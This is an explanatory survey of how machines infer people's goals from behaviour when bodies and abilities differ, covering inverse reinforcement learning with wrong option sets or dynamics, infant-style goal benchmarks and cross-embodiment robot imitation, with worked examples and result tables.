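Suppose a path leads past a bench to a locked gate, with a park behind it. The key hangs on a hook at the start of the path. A man walks past the key without taking it. The observer at first considers the bench and the park equally likely goals. It expects someone who plans the whole trip to the park to forget the key only 5% of the time. If it assumes that he plans the whole trip, it gives the park a probability of about 0.05.

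An observer might instead allow a 40% chance that the man looks only a few steps ahead. If he does, he won't think about the gate until he reaches it, so he will walk past the key wherever he is going. The probability that he walks past the key on the way to the park is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, and the observer still gives the park a probability of about 0.30.

He goes past the bench, tries the gate and comes back for the key. Both observers now correctly infer that he wants the park, but the one with the bounded planner also gives a probability of 0.93 that he plans only a few steps ahead. When he walks past the key the next day, that observer gives the park a probability of 0.48, while the other repeats its mistake.

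This observer can infer part of the planner together with the goal because it considers only two planners, both of which try to get what the man wants. That restriction is a normative assumption, so the result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They mention work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences along with short-sighted planning or a tendency to give in to nearby temptation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds a 2020 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to this line of work on bounded reasoning, and reports that people have little trouble recognising and allowing for one another's mistakes.

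A bounded planner handles only the mistakes its designers thought of. An observer can avoid describing the mistakes at all if it knows how large they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have the observer declare a limit ε on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The observer keeps every reward that respects the limit for everyone it has watched:

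best possible total − person's total ≤ ε

Each new person can only shorten the list of possible goals. But suppose the observer assumes that the man at the bus stop falls at most 0.5 short of the best possible result. If catching the bus is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, he falls 0.8 short on average, because he catches it one day in five. The observer will then cross his true goal off the list. A limit of 0.9 would keep his true goal, but also many false ones.

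### Learning how people behave from known goals

The remaining remedy is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. The impossibility result doesn't apply because it covers inference from behaviour alone, and here the observer also knows the goals.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to go straight from behaviour to reward, without modelling how the person plans. One part of the network, f, turns a set of demonstrations into a short numerical code for the task. Another part, g, takes the code and a state x and predicts the reward there. Training reduces the average of

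( g(x, f(demonstrations)) − R(x) )²

over many tasks whose rewards R are known. When demonstrations leave some doubt, the network learns to predict the average. If people who walk towards the kitchen in a certain way want coffee 70% of the time and tea otherwise, it will give coffee a reward of about 0.7 and tea 0.3. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, acting on these averages does as well as anyone could on the same evidence.

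They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrator only reached towards the destination, as a person might point. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. A robot given the true rewards scored 0.90, and three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

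The method also worked when the demonstrator circled around the wrong spot. It handled consistently wrong behaviour better than random behaviour, because an error that stays the same can be undone. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. With just 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score for picking and placing after those circling demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Programs produced all the demonstrations, so the results don't show how well the method infers what people are trying to achieve.

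*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses known goals in a simpler way. It learns one policy for each possible goal from examples of the actor pursuing that goal. Given part of a new path, it picks the goal whose policy comes closest to the actor's moves. In the paper's example, a person lives southwest of a grocery shop and northwest of an office. The walk to the shop is the same length whether the person goes north or east first, but this person always goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer that has learned this habit will choose the office, while one that assumes only efficiency can't tell which place is the goal.

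In a simulated version with two goals, GRAIL identified every goal from the first 20 to 40% of the path, while a method that assumes nearly optimal behaviour did about as well as guessing. The test was easy for GRAIL because the two habitual routes differed from the first step. Other tests compared actors who took the shortest path with actors who made needless turns. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the version of GRAIL that copies the demonstrator's choices, when the observer had seen 30% of the path.

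| Actor's behaviour | Possible goals | GRAIL | Method that assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Needless turns | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Assuming the actor was optimal worked better than copying when that assumption was true. GRAIL had only seven examples of each goal to learn from, and a good assumption can help more than a few examples. Another version of GRAIL, which also practises in the simulated world, scored 0.92 when there were six goals and the actor took the shortest paths, higher than both other methods.

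A learned model can work for an unfamiliar body without representing it. If the training examples include the woman with the stiff shoulder, the model learns to treat her left-handed reaches as a sign that she is going for a cup. But it doesn't represent why she reaches that way, so it can't adjust when the reason changes. Schwarzer and colleagues require behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as behaviour in training, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test changes in dynamics. If she has an operation and starts to reach with her right hand, an observer relying on the old examples may misread her goal until she provides new ones.

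## What happens when the observer is wrong about what the person can do?

An observer who wrongly believes that someone can take an action may infer that they place a high value on not taking it. Suppose a library keeps its history books upstairs and has no lift, and a man who uses a wheelchair borrows novels from the ground floor every week. An observer who thinks he can climb stairs will conclude that he doesn't care for history. Steinhardt and Evans describe this kind of mistake in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning.

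As in the ramp example, watching for longer makes the mistake worse. Each time he stays downstairs on a visit, the observer infers a stronger dislike, without limit.

The observer gets no warning of its mistake either, because it correctly predicts that he will stay downstairs. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an algorithm trained only to predict actions can easily infer the wrong values. "He dislikes history" and "he can't get to the history books" predict the same behaviour while the library has no lift. If the library installs one, only the first explanation still predicts that he will stay downstairs.

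A person's inability doesn't have to be physical. In one of their examples, someone keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A program that infers goals from key presses may conclude that this person wants to reset passwords. Missing information can mislead an observer in the same way. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes he knew the opening hours may infer that he wanted a walk.

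### When the observer has the wrong list of options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this error formally. Let H be the set of options that a woman really has, and M the set that a machine thinks she has. She chooses from H, but the machine interprets her choice using M:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(reward function) × exp(β r(choice)) / Σ exp(β r(c))

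Here r(c) is the reward the function gives to option c, and the sum covers every c in M. M is the set of options the machine believes she has, which may differ from what the machine can do itself.

In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A robot thinks she also considered a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

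Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether M leaves out options, adds them or does both, and by whether the woman can really take the option that best serves her true goal, out of all the options in either set. The last column of the table applies to a machine that assumes she can do exactly what it can.

| Class | The machine's error | Can she take the best option? | The machine's abilities compared with hers |
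|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out options | Yes | Less able |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | More able |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | More able in some ways, less in others |
| B2 | Adds options | No | More able |
| B3 | Does both | No | More able in some ways, less in others |

There is no class B1, because a machine that only leaves options out never lists an option the person lacks, even if that option would be the best one. The delivery robot at the library ramp wrongly counted the stairs among the man's options. Its error belongs to A2 if he wanted the café, which was easier to reach by the ramp than by the stairs, and to B2 if he wanted the library.

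A machine less able than the person may discover its mistake when it sees her do something it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour, and they leave such cases out of their classes. A machine that can do everything she can, and more, never gets this signal.

### Learning the opposite of what someone wants

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is crossing a hospital site in the rain and wants to stay dry. A tunnel would keep her dry, but it has steps. The courtyard route takes one minute in the rain and the street route takes two, so she takes the courtyard. A robot that can climb steps is watching her. It thinks she is equally likely to lose or gain 1 unit of reward for each minute in the rain, and it uses β = 1.

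| Routes the robot thinks she could take | Class | Probability that she dislikes rain |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard, street | Correct | 0.73 |
| Courtyard, street, tunnel | B2 | 0.50 |
| Courtyard, tunnel | B3 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the robot can't open the heavy gate to the street and assumes that she can't either, so it infers that she turned down a dry route for a wet one. If she crosses the courtyard on three days, this robot will put the odds at about 20 to 1 that she enjoys the rain, whereas a robot with the correct list would put them at 20 to 1 that she dislikes it.

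The street matters because she avoided it. If M includes everything she can do, it normally includes something worse than what she chose, and her decision not to choose it is some evidence of what she wants. The worst inference occurs when her choice is the worst option in M, and Freedman and colleagues show that this can happen only in class B3.

The researchers tested the classes in four simulated grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited list. The robot inferred how much the person minded lava and time, then planned its own path. The researchers measured the robot's *regret*, the true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list. They ran each class 24 times.

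| Class | Average regret |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 |
| A2 | −0.04 |
| A3 | −0.001 |
| B2 | 0.23 |
| B3 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to how well the robot did. A few large regrets raised the average for B3, where the largest was 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2. In one B3 example, the person had two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list, that path was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

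Regret can be negative because a robot with the wrong list sometimes guesses the true reward better than one with the right list. This is also why some errors do no harm on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists. If the robot loses 3 units of reward by using the first list when the second is correct, it gains 3 by using the second when the first is correct. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. But a robot that is stronger than everyone it watches, and judges their abilities by its own, will add options much more often than it leaves them out, so its errors won't cancel in this way.

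When the robot credits the person with options they don't have, the harm depends on whether the person can take the best option. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered one path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this mistake led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large M, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is only partly good advice when bodies differ. In the hospital example, adding the street, which the woman can use and the robot can't, raised the probability of the right answer from 0.27 to 0.50. Removing the tunnel, which only the robot can use, raised it to 0.73. Designers should therefore readily include options that only the person has, but be much more careful about including options that only the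 machine has. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their lists at random, whereas a person who can't climb steps is missing the same kind of option everywhere.

### When the observer has the wrong dynamics

An observer can also know which actions a person can take but be wrong about what those actions do. Under the standard models of choice, even a small error of this kind can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward, and a more realistic model of the person's psychology wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Skalse and Abate's proof allows rewards to depend on the outcome of each action, and it covers any model in which choices depend only on how good each action is on average, including models with systematic mistakes.

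Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found a milder result for rewards that depend only on the state. Their learner doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics, so it reasons with its own. It looks for a way of acting that would put it in each state as often as the demonstrator. They compare it with a learner whose demonstrator has the same dynamics as the learner, and prove that

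loss ≤ γ × (largest reward) × d / (1 − γ)²

Here d measures how much the two sets of dynamics differ. It is the largest total, for any action, of the absolute differences in the probability of each possible next state. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 90d. If an action fails 1 percentage point more often under one set of dynamics, d is 0.02 and the limit is 1.8. Once the difference in failure rates passes about 11 percentage points, the limit is larger than any possible loss.

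An example adapted from the paper shows how the loss arises. Suppose a woman with a tremor puts a cup on a shelf. One time in ten, she drops it and it breaks. A cup on the shelf is worth 1 at every later step, and a broken cup is worth −1. A robot notices that one cup in ten ends up broken. Since its own hand never slips, it infers a reward under which it drops one cup in ten on purpose. This earns it 7.2 over time, compared with 9 if it had always placed the cup safely. The loss of 1.8 is a tenth of the maximum given by the formula, but it grows in proportion to how often she slips.

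Viano and colleagues reduce this error by training the learner against an imaginary opponent that, with a fixed probability, takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes over one time in ten, it accounts for all the broken cups, and the robot can match the woman's results while always trying to place the cup safely.

The method requires a rough estimate of how much the demonstrator's dynamics differ from the learner's. In simulated grids, the ordinary learner did worse as the demonstrator's moves became less reliable, while the new method performed close to a learner that was given the true reward. When the demonstrator was fairly reliable, the new method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it was too cautious.

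### When the person is wrong about the dynamics

People can also be mistaken about what their own actions will do. Someone with a new powered wheelchair may keep hitting door frames because she expects it to turn more slowly than it does. An observer who knows exactly how the chair moves might conclude that she wants to hit them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, assume that such a person acts almost optimally given what she believes her actions will do.

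Their method begins by watching her perform tasks whose goals it already knows. For each task, it computes the value of every action under some guess T about her beliefs:

Q(x, a) = E[R(x, a, x′) + γV(x′)], with x′ drawn from T

V(x) = log Σ exp(Q(x, a))

The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities, and the method adjusts T until the actions she took are as likely as possible. It fits T to her actions because their outcomes alone would show how the chair moves, not how she expected it to move. The method then uses T to infer her goals in new tasks.

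With data from only one task, the method could explain anything the person did by assuming she believes every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks with different goals. They also try assuming that she expects each action to have the real effect of one of her available actions, as if she had mixed up the controls. They assume that her beliefs stay the same while she is observed and that the real dynamics are known.

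Researchers simulated actors with badly wrong beliefs about how they would move around a grid. Their method recovered those beliefs more accurately with data from more tasks. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to find what these actors wanted, but succeeded when given the learned beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose.

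Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The method found that their actions made more sense for a slower game. It helped them by calculating where each key press would have taken the craft in that slower game, then applying the action that would take it there in the real one.

With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They rated these statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

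| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The change in the second row was not significant. Players felt that the game did what they intended much more often, even though the program was replacing their key presses.

The help also made the craft fly 30% more slowly on average. A slower craft is probably easier to land, so the better results don't show exactly how well the program inferred the players' beliefs. Nobody could check this directly because the players' true beliefs were unknown. The models of those beliefs were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the tasks where positions varied continuously.

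The same method could in principle be used to learn about a person's physical limits. A man who can't climb stairs plans as if trying to climb them would leave him where he is, and T could represent this. The method couldn't distinguish between his being unable to climb and only believing that he is, because he would make the same choices either way. For the same reason, the difference doesn't matter for inferring his goal, but it could matter for a machine designed to help him.

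### More answers don't correct a wrong model

A machine could instead ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. It then wouldn't have to interpret their movements, but it would still have to estimate what each outcome was like for them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a machine that observes only part of what is relevant and estimates the rest with an imperfect model. For example, a man might say which of two walks he preferred, while the machine has to estimate from his pace how tired each one made him.

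They prove an upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. Leaving out some details, it has the form

error ≤ A/√N + B√ε

N is the number of comparisons, ε limits the average error in the machine's estimates of what it can't see, and A and B depend on the problem. Making four times as many comparisons halves the first term but doesn't reduce the second. Halving the second term requires cutting ε to a quarter of its value. The dynamics in this work describe how the hidden situation changes and need not involve anyone's body. But if the machine is wrong about how quickly the man tires, asking him about more walks may not correct what it infers about his preferences.

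### Learning what someone can do

An observer can learn about a person's abilities more easily when their goal is already clear. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a man can reach the top shelf. If he can reach it, he uses a stool one time in ten, and if he can't, he always uses one. When the robot knows he wants a tin from that shelf and sees him fetch the stool, the probability that he can reach the shelf falls to 9%. If the robot didn't know his goal, the stool would be weaker evidence, because he might be fetching it to change a light bulb. If the tin were on a low shelf, the robot would learn nothing about whether he can reach the top one.

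Abilities also tend to last longer than goals. The man may want a tin today and a book tomorrow, but his reach will be the same. A machine can therefore combine evidence from many tasks to estimate what he can do, as infants did when they learned how well each animated character could jump.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that carry things together. A helper watches a robot with unknown physical limits carry an object with a partner, then takes the partner's place on a new task with obstacles. The helper knows the goal of each demonstration and works out how likely both robots' actions would be under each possible set of limits. In one setting, two robot arms on moving bases carry a beam, and there are 475 possible sets of limits.

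The partner's actions matter because the partner may compensate for what the other robot can't do. If two people carry a sofa and one keeps turning so that the other never has to walk backwards, an observer can learn about the second person's limits by watching the first. When the helper used the actions of both robots, it did nearly as well on the new tasks as one that knew the true limits. All the tests were simulations, with three sets of limits in each of three settings. The robots also chose their actions by the rule that the helper's method assumed, and real people wouldn't follow that rule so closely.

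Ye and colleagues describe other helpers that estimate how high someone can reach or how much they can lift. One of these, CHAIC, uses language models to infer a partner's goals and physical limits during the task, so it may have to work out both at once.

A failed attempt can show both what a person wants and what they can't do. If a woman stretches towards a jar three times and can't reach it, she probably wants the jar and needs help to get it. *MindHelper* (2026), a set of test scenarios for assistive robots, treats repeated failure as a clue to an unstated goal and includes wheelchair users and children among the people who may need help.

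But people rarely attempt what they already know they can't do. The man at the library never tries the stairs, so a robot that waits for him to fail will learn nothing. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its list of the person's options with the person. It could ask the man once whether he can use stairs, and his answer would explain why he never goes up to the history books.

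## How well do current AI systems recover human goals across bodies?

Looking-time experiments don't require infants to speak or follow instructions, so researchers can give nearly the same tests to computer programs. They show a program several videos of an agent and then two possible endings, and measure which ending it predicted less accurately. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) and *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) each provide a collection of such tests. Roboticists set a harder problem, in which a machine watches one body pursue a goal and then has to pursue the same goal with a different body.

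### Infant experiments for machines

BIB shows simple shapes moving around a grid of walls, viewed from above. One test adapts Woodward's experiment with a hand and two toys. In eight videos, a shape goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places. In the unexpected ending, the shape goes to the old location, where the other object now is. A program passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would pass half the time.

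Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Two predicted the shape's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The networks had trained on most of a set of 28,000 practice episodes, in which every agent behaved as expected.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) tested an inverse planner on the benchmark (BIB). The planner uses the Boltzmann rule to infer each agent's preferences and β from the eight videos. If walls surround an object, the planner removes that object from the agent's choice set. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants in each task.

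The table shows whether infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending, and how often the programs passed.

| Unexpected ending | Infants looked longer | Inverse planner | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a detour it no longer needs | Yes | 94.9% | 93–99% |
| Agent goes to the old place for a different object | Yes | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| Agent drops its favourite (compared with a newcomer choosing the same object) | No | 99.2% | 48–50% |
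| Agent drops its favourite while it can still reach it | No | 99.7% | 74–82% |
| Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No | 98.5% | 67–80% |

The networks had learned to predict short paths but not what an agent wanted. Two of them usually predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had chosen before. The third scored 26% on the second test, far below chance, because it predicted that the shape would return to the same place. In the test with a key, the networks mostly predicted that the shape would go straight to the object. They scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but only 47 to 63% when they had to recognise that a barrier made the key necessary.

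Tan and colleagues made the task easier for the inverse planner by giving it the positions of the agents, objects and walls instead of video, and by building in the rules of the grid. It also passed tests that infants did not, so its high scores don't show that it reasons like an infant. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar key, or walls that changed position between videos, may have confused the infants.

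Infants' preferences were also small. A hypothetical observer that found nothing surprising would have matched their looking pattern more closely than any of the networks did. This makes infants a poor standard for ranking machines in detail, although infants in two experiments passed the preferred-object test that all three networks failed.

AGENT uses three-dimensional animations in which a ball, cone or cube encounters walls, ramps and gaps. Its four scenarios cover preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the effort an agent will make for a goal. Shu and colleagues asked adults to rate how surprising the endings were. Individual adults ranked a pair of endings correctly 91% of the time. The researchers then compared a neural network with an inverse planner that includes a physics simulation.

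| What the program had trained on | Inverse planner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of trial | 96% | 90% |
| Every type in the scenario except the one tested | 94% | 65% |
| Every scenario except the one tested | 94% | 71% |

The network nearly matched an adult when it had trained on every type of trial, but it relied on cues that failed on types it had not trained on. In one type, the unexpected ending shows the agent passing through a solid wall. Without training on that type, the network rated this ending as the more surprising one only 5% of the time.

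The planner made its worst errors because it had learned wrong estimates of how much effort actions take. It sometimes predicted that an agent would walk around a small wall that the agent actually jumped over. Seeing the agent's earlier behaviour partly corrected these errors, and accuracy would have fallen by another 10 to 15% without it.

An observer with a different body could easily make the same mistake about effort, but neither benchmark tests for it directly. The agents have different preferences, and in BIB some move less efficiently than others. But no test requires the observer to learn that a wall is easy for one agent to jump and hard for another, as ten-month-olds did in Pomiechowska and Csibra's experiment. The neural networks are also from 2021 and learned only from the benchmarks' own material, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI models.

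### Recognising the goals of real people

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test of whether vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, can infer a person's goal from recordings made from that person's point of view. The test used 3,477 recordings from 348 people, along with each person's true goal. When choosing the goal from a list, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the models had to come up with a goal themselves, they gave a relevant one only 55% of the time.

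The second figure is more relevant to a helper such as a household robot, which won't be given a list of four goals its owner might have. Such a list makes inference easier by ruling out almost every goal in advance. But the two scores are not strictly comparable, since someone has to decide which of a model's own answers count as relevant. Larger models did much better than smaller ones, so models released since mid-2025 may well have narrowed the gap.

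Recording from the person's point of view also makes the problem easier, because the camera captures roughly what the person sees. A robot across the room has to infer what the person sees. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested models on understanding intentions (200 tests) and on taking another person's perspective (241 tests). The models were better at understanding intentions. Such a model could still assume, like the robot in the earlier example, that a man searching the hall can see the keys behind the fruit bowl.

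### A shared measure of progress

To act on a goal such as "she wants the table clean", a robot must be able to tell how close the table is to being clean. XIRL, which Kevin Zakka and colleagues published in 2021, learns to measure this kind of progress from videos of different bodies doing the same task. A neural network turns each frame into a numerical code. During training, the method takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the most similar code in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first video. If this isn't the starting frame, the training adjusts the codes.

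Suppose one video shows a long stick sweeping blocks into a corner in a single stroke, and another shows a short stick pushing them there one by one. The matches work best when the code represents how much of the task is done, because this is what the two videos have in common. XIRL then averages the codes of the final frames to get a target code g. A robot with a new body practises the task with the reward

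R(x) = −distance(code of x, g)

An agent with a new body can use XIRL's reward without copying anyone's movements, but the reward only measures how closely a scene resembles the end of a successful video. XIRL needs videos that all show the same task and end in success, so whoever chose them has already identified the goal.

*RL from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Models* (2026) takes matching further. One model learns to predict what happens next in videos of an expert. Another translates the learner's video to look like the expert's. The learner gets a higher reward when the first model assigns the translated video a higher probability. This rewards the learner for looking like the expert throughout the task, which makes it even less necessary for the learner to represent what the expert wanted.

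### Searching for the goal that fits

Goal Inference Imitation Learning, the method in *Freeze the Policy, Infer the Goal*, searches for a goal. It first trains an agent to reach many different goals with its own body, using recordings without task labels. The agent gets more reward as it gets closer to each goal. It also learns a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions.

The method then freezes the agent's policy and shows it a demonstration by a different body or from a different camera angle. A goal is a list of numbers that the policy takes as input. For each goal it tries, the method uses the world model to imagine what the agent would do, and picks the goal for which

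mismatch(imagined states, demonstrated states)

is smallest. It measures the mismatch by *optimal transport*, the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto another. Suppose the demonstration shows someone 0, 2 and 4 metres along a corridor. If one goal would take the agent to 0, 2 and 3 metres, the mismatch is 1. If another would take it to 0, 1 and 1 metres, the mismatch is 4, so the first goal fits better.

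The agent keeps the skills it has learned because the policy doesn't change. The method outperformed its baselines on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks for simulated bodies, both when the demonstrator had a different body and when the camera angle changed.

This is close to inverse planning, but it plans with the observer's own body, so it can fail if the two bodies would take different routes to the same goal. Suppose a robot that can climb stairs watches a man in a wheelchair go up the library ramp, and the video ends before he reaches the door. The robot would take the stairs to the door, so its imagined trip there looks little like the video. Its imagined trip to the notice board beside the ramp looks much more like the video, so the search would pick the notice board. If the video also showed him going in, the door would fit better.

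*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* addresses a related source of error. It trains a network to infer a goal directly from a demonstration, accounting for how hard different states are to reach. If a man walks down a hall and opens a high cupboard, the open cupboard is better evidence of what he wanted than the hall is, because he would have passed through the hall on the way to almost anything but would rarely have opened the cupboard without meaning to. The paper proves that its method recovers the demonstrator's intent, and that similar methods without this correction can infer the wrong reward.

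The difficulty of reaching a state also depends on the body. A drone could hover beside the high cupboard as easily as in the hall. If it assumed the cupboard was just as easy for the man to reach, it would underestimate how much his effort revealed about his goal.

### Predicting the next stage of a task

In *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot infers a more immediate goal, namely what its own camera should show a moment from now if it is keeping up with the demonstration. JEPA stands for *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, a kind of network that turns images into numerical codes and predicts future codes instead of future pixels, so it can leave out details such as lighting and background texture.

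The robot first learns a world model from its own movements:

zₖ₊₁ ≈ F(zₖ, sₖ, aₖ)

Here zₖ is the code for what the robot's camera shows at step k, sₖ is the position of its arm, and aₖ is its action. A second network, the Dreamer Predictor, takes the robot's current view and two frames from the demonstration, one slightly later than the other. It predicts the code for what the robot should see at the later moment. It learns from matched videos of the two bodies doing the same task, by reducing the squared difference between the predicted code and the real one. The researchers then keep this network unchanged and adjust the world model to work with its predictions.

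To choose its actions, the robot starts with random sequences and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the sequences that come closest to the predicted code, tries variations on them, and repeats. It moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when its camera view is close enough to the one it was aiming for, because one arm may need more time than another for the same stage.

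He and colleagues tested the system with pairs of robot arms. In simulation, a Sawyer arm demonstrated each task and a Franka arm had to do it. In the laboratory, a UR5e arm demonstrated for a real Franka. The tasks included pushing a button, lifting a cup, closing a laptop and taking the lid off a pot. The two rival methods were VPP, which chooses actions using features from a video-prediction model, and XSkill, which matches the demonstration to a library of learned skills. The table gives average success rates.

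| Setting | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, practised tasks | 31% | 47% | 39% |
| Simulation, tasks seen only on video | 45% | 28% | 17% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 36% | 4% | 3% |
| Real arms, practised tasks | 43% | 65% | 45% |
| Real arms, tasks seen only on video | 55% | 53% | 40% |
| Real arms, new tasks | 25% | 0% | 5% |

Demo-JEPA was worse at tasks the Franka had practised but much better at new ones. The last row covers only 40 attempts per method. Demo-JEPA succeeded in ten, XSkill in two and VPP in none.

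The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of videos per task. When the researchers kept all the simulated tasks but only a fifth of the matched videos for each, the success rate on new tasks was 27%, compared with 18% when they kept all the videos for only a fifth of the tasks.

No people gave demonstrations in these experiments, and two robot arms with grippers are much more alike than a gripper and a human hand. The researchers made the Franka follow the Sawyer's gripper path in the simulated training videos, so the predictor learned from tasks in which copying the path was possible.

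The system also never has to infer why the demonstrator acts as it does. It follows the demonstration through a series of intermediate scenes, each of which is a goal only in a narrow sense. If the demonstrator took a detour because its arm was short, nothing in the method would make the robot skip the detour.

Robots can share broader goals if people describe them. In *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment* (2026), seven different robots worked together on multistep tasks in 30 real-world scenarios. The system learned to link robots' movements to intentions that people had written in ordinary language, so each robot could pursue a shared intention in its own way. This is good evidence that a goal can transfer between different bodies once someone has put it into words, but the written descriptions left the robots with much less to infer.

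### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people show far more tasks than roboticists could demonstrate with robots. But Zhai, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Imitating What Works* that a video of a person moving an object shows a lot about how the object should move and much less about how a robot without a human-like hand should hold it. Even a firm grip can prevent a robot from completing the task. For example, a robot that holds a jug securely by the spout may be unable to pour.

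One system takes the object's movement from the human video and tries it in simulation with different grips. It labels each grip by whether the robot could complete the movement with it, and a policy learns from these labels which grips suit the task. In real-world tests, choosing grips this way worked much more reliably than accepting any stable grip, and the method required no recordings of robots.

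Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, also use human video to help a robot learn from its own failures. They train three models on the videos. The first proposes how the wrist should move and how far the hand should close, which apply to a gripper as well as a hand. The second predicts how a movement will change the scene. The third estimates how close the scene is to success, much as XIRL does.

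The researchers then adapt the models using the robot's own attempts. When the robot makes a recoverable mistake, the system generates possible corrections, predicts the outcome of each, and adds the one with the highest estimated progress to the robot's training data. Across seven real tasks, such as wiping a table and getting a drink out of a microwave, the success rate rose from 40% to 81%.

On five of these tasks, simply copying expert demonstrations succeeded 41% of the time, the best rival method 76% and the full system 85%. Adding the correction step to π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* already trained on a large amount of robot data, raised its success rate from 63% to 88%. Such models take in images and instructions and output robot movements. Training on human video therefore worked almost as well as extensive training on robot data, as long as the robot could also learn from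 its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues chose the tasks, so the robot didn't have to infer that someone wanted a drink from the microwave. It learned to recognise progress towards a known result, and most of its improvement came from learning how to achieve that result with its own body.

### Obstacles, accidents and unfinished actions

A successful demonstration with no distractions can't show whether a machine inferred a goal or matched an outcome, because both lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when the demonstration includes something the person did not want for its own sake.

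VentureBeat describes an earlier system for handling such cases in a kitchen. A cook prepared tomato soup and tinned meat, but a cracker box, a mustard bottle and a sugar box were in the way. A robot that treated every moved object as part of the goal would learn to rearrange the groceries. The researchers used inverse planning to consider why the cook had moved each object, and the system then described the goal in symbols a robot could use. They recorded 96 demonstrations of 24 tasks, using half the tasks for training and half for testing. Reasoning about motion improved task success by more than 20%. In one demonstration the cook moved the sugar box, but the robot left it alone because the box was not in the way in its own kitchen.

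Bayes' rule shows why the position of the box matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cook wants the cracker box somewhere else for its own sake, and that if she does, she moves it 95% of the time. If she only wants the soup, she moves the box 90% of the time when it blocks her hand and 5% of the time when it doesn't. After seeing her move it, an observer should put the chance that she wanted it moved for its own sake at 31% if it was in her way and 89% if it wasn't.

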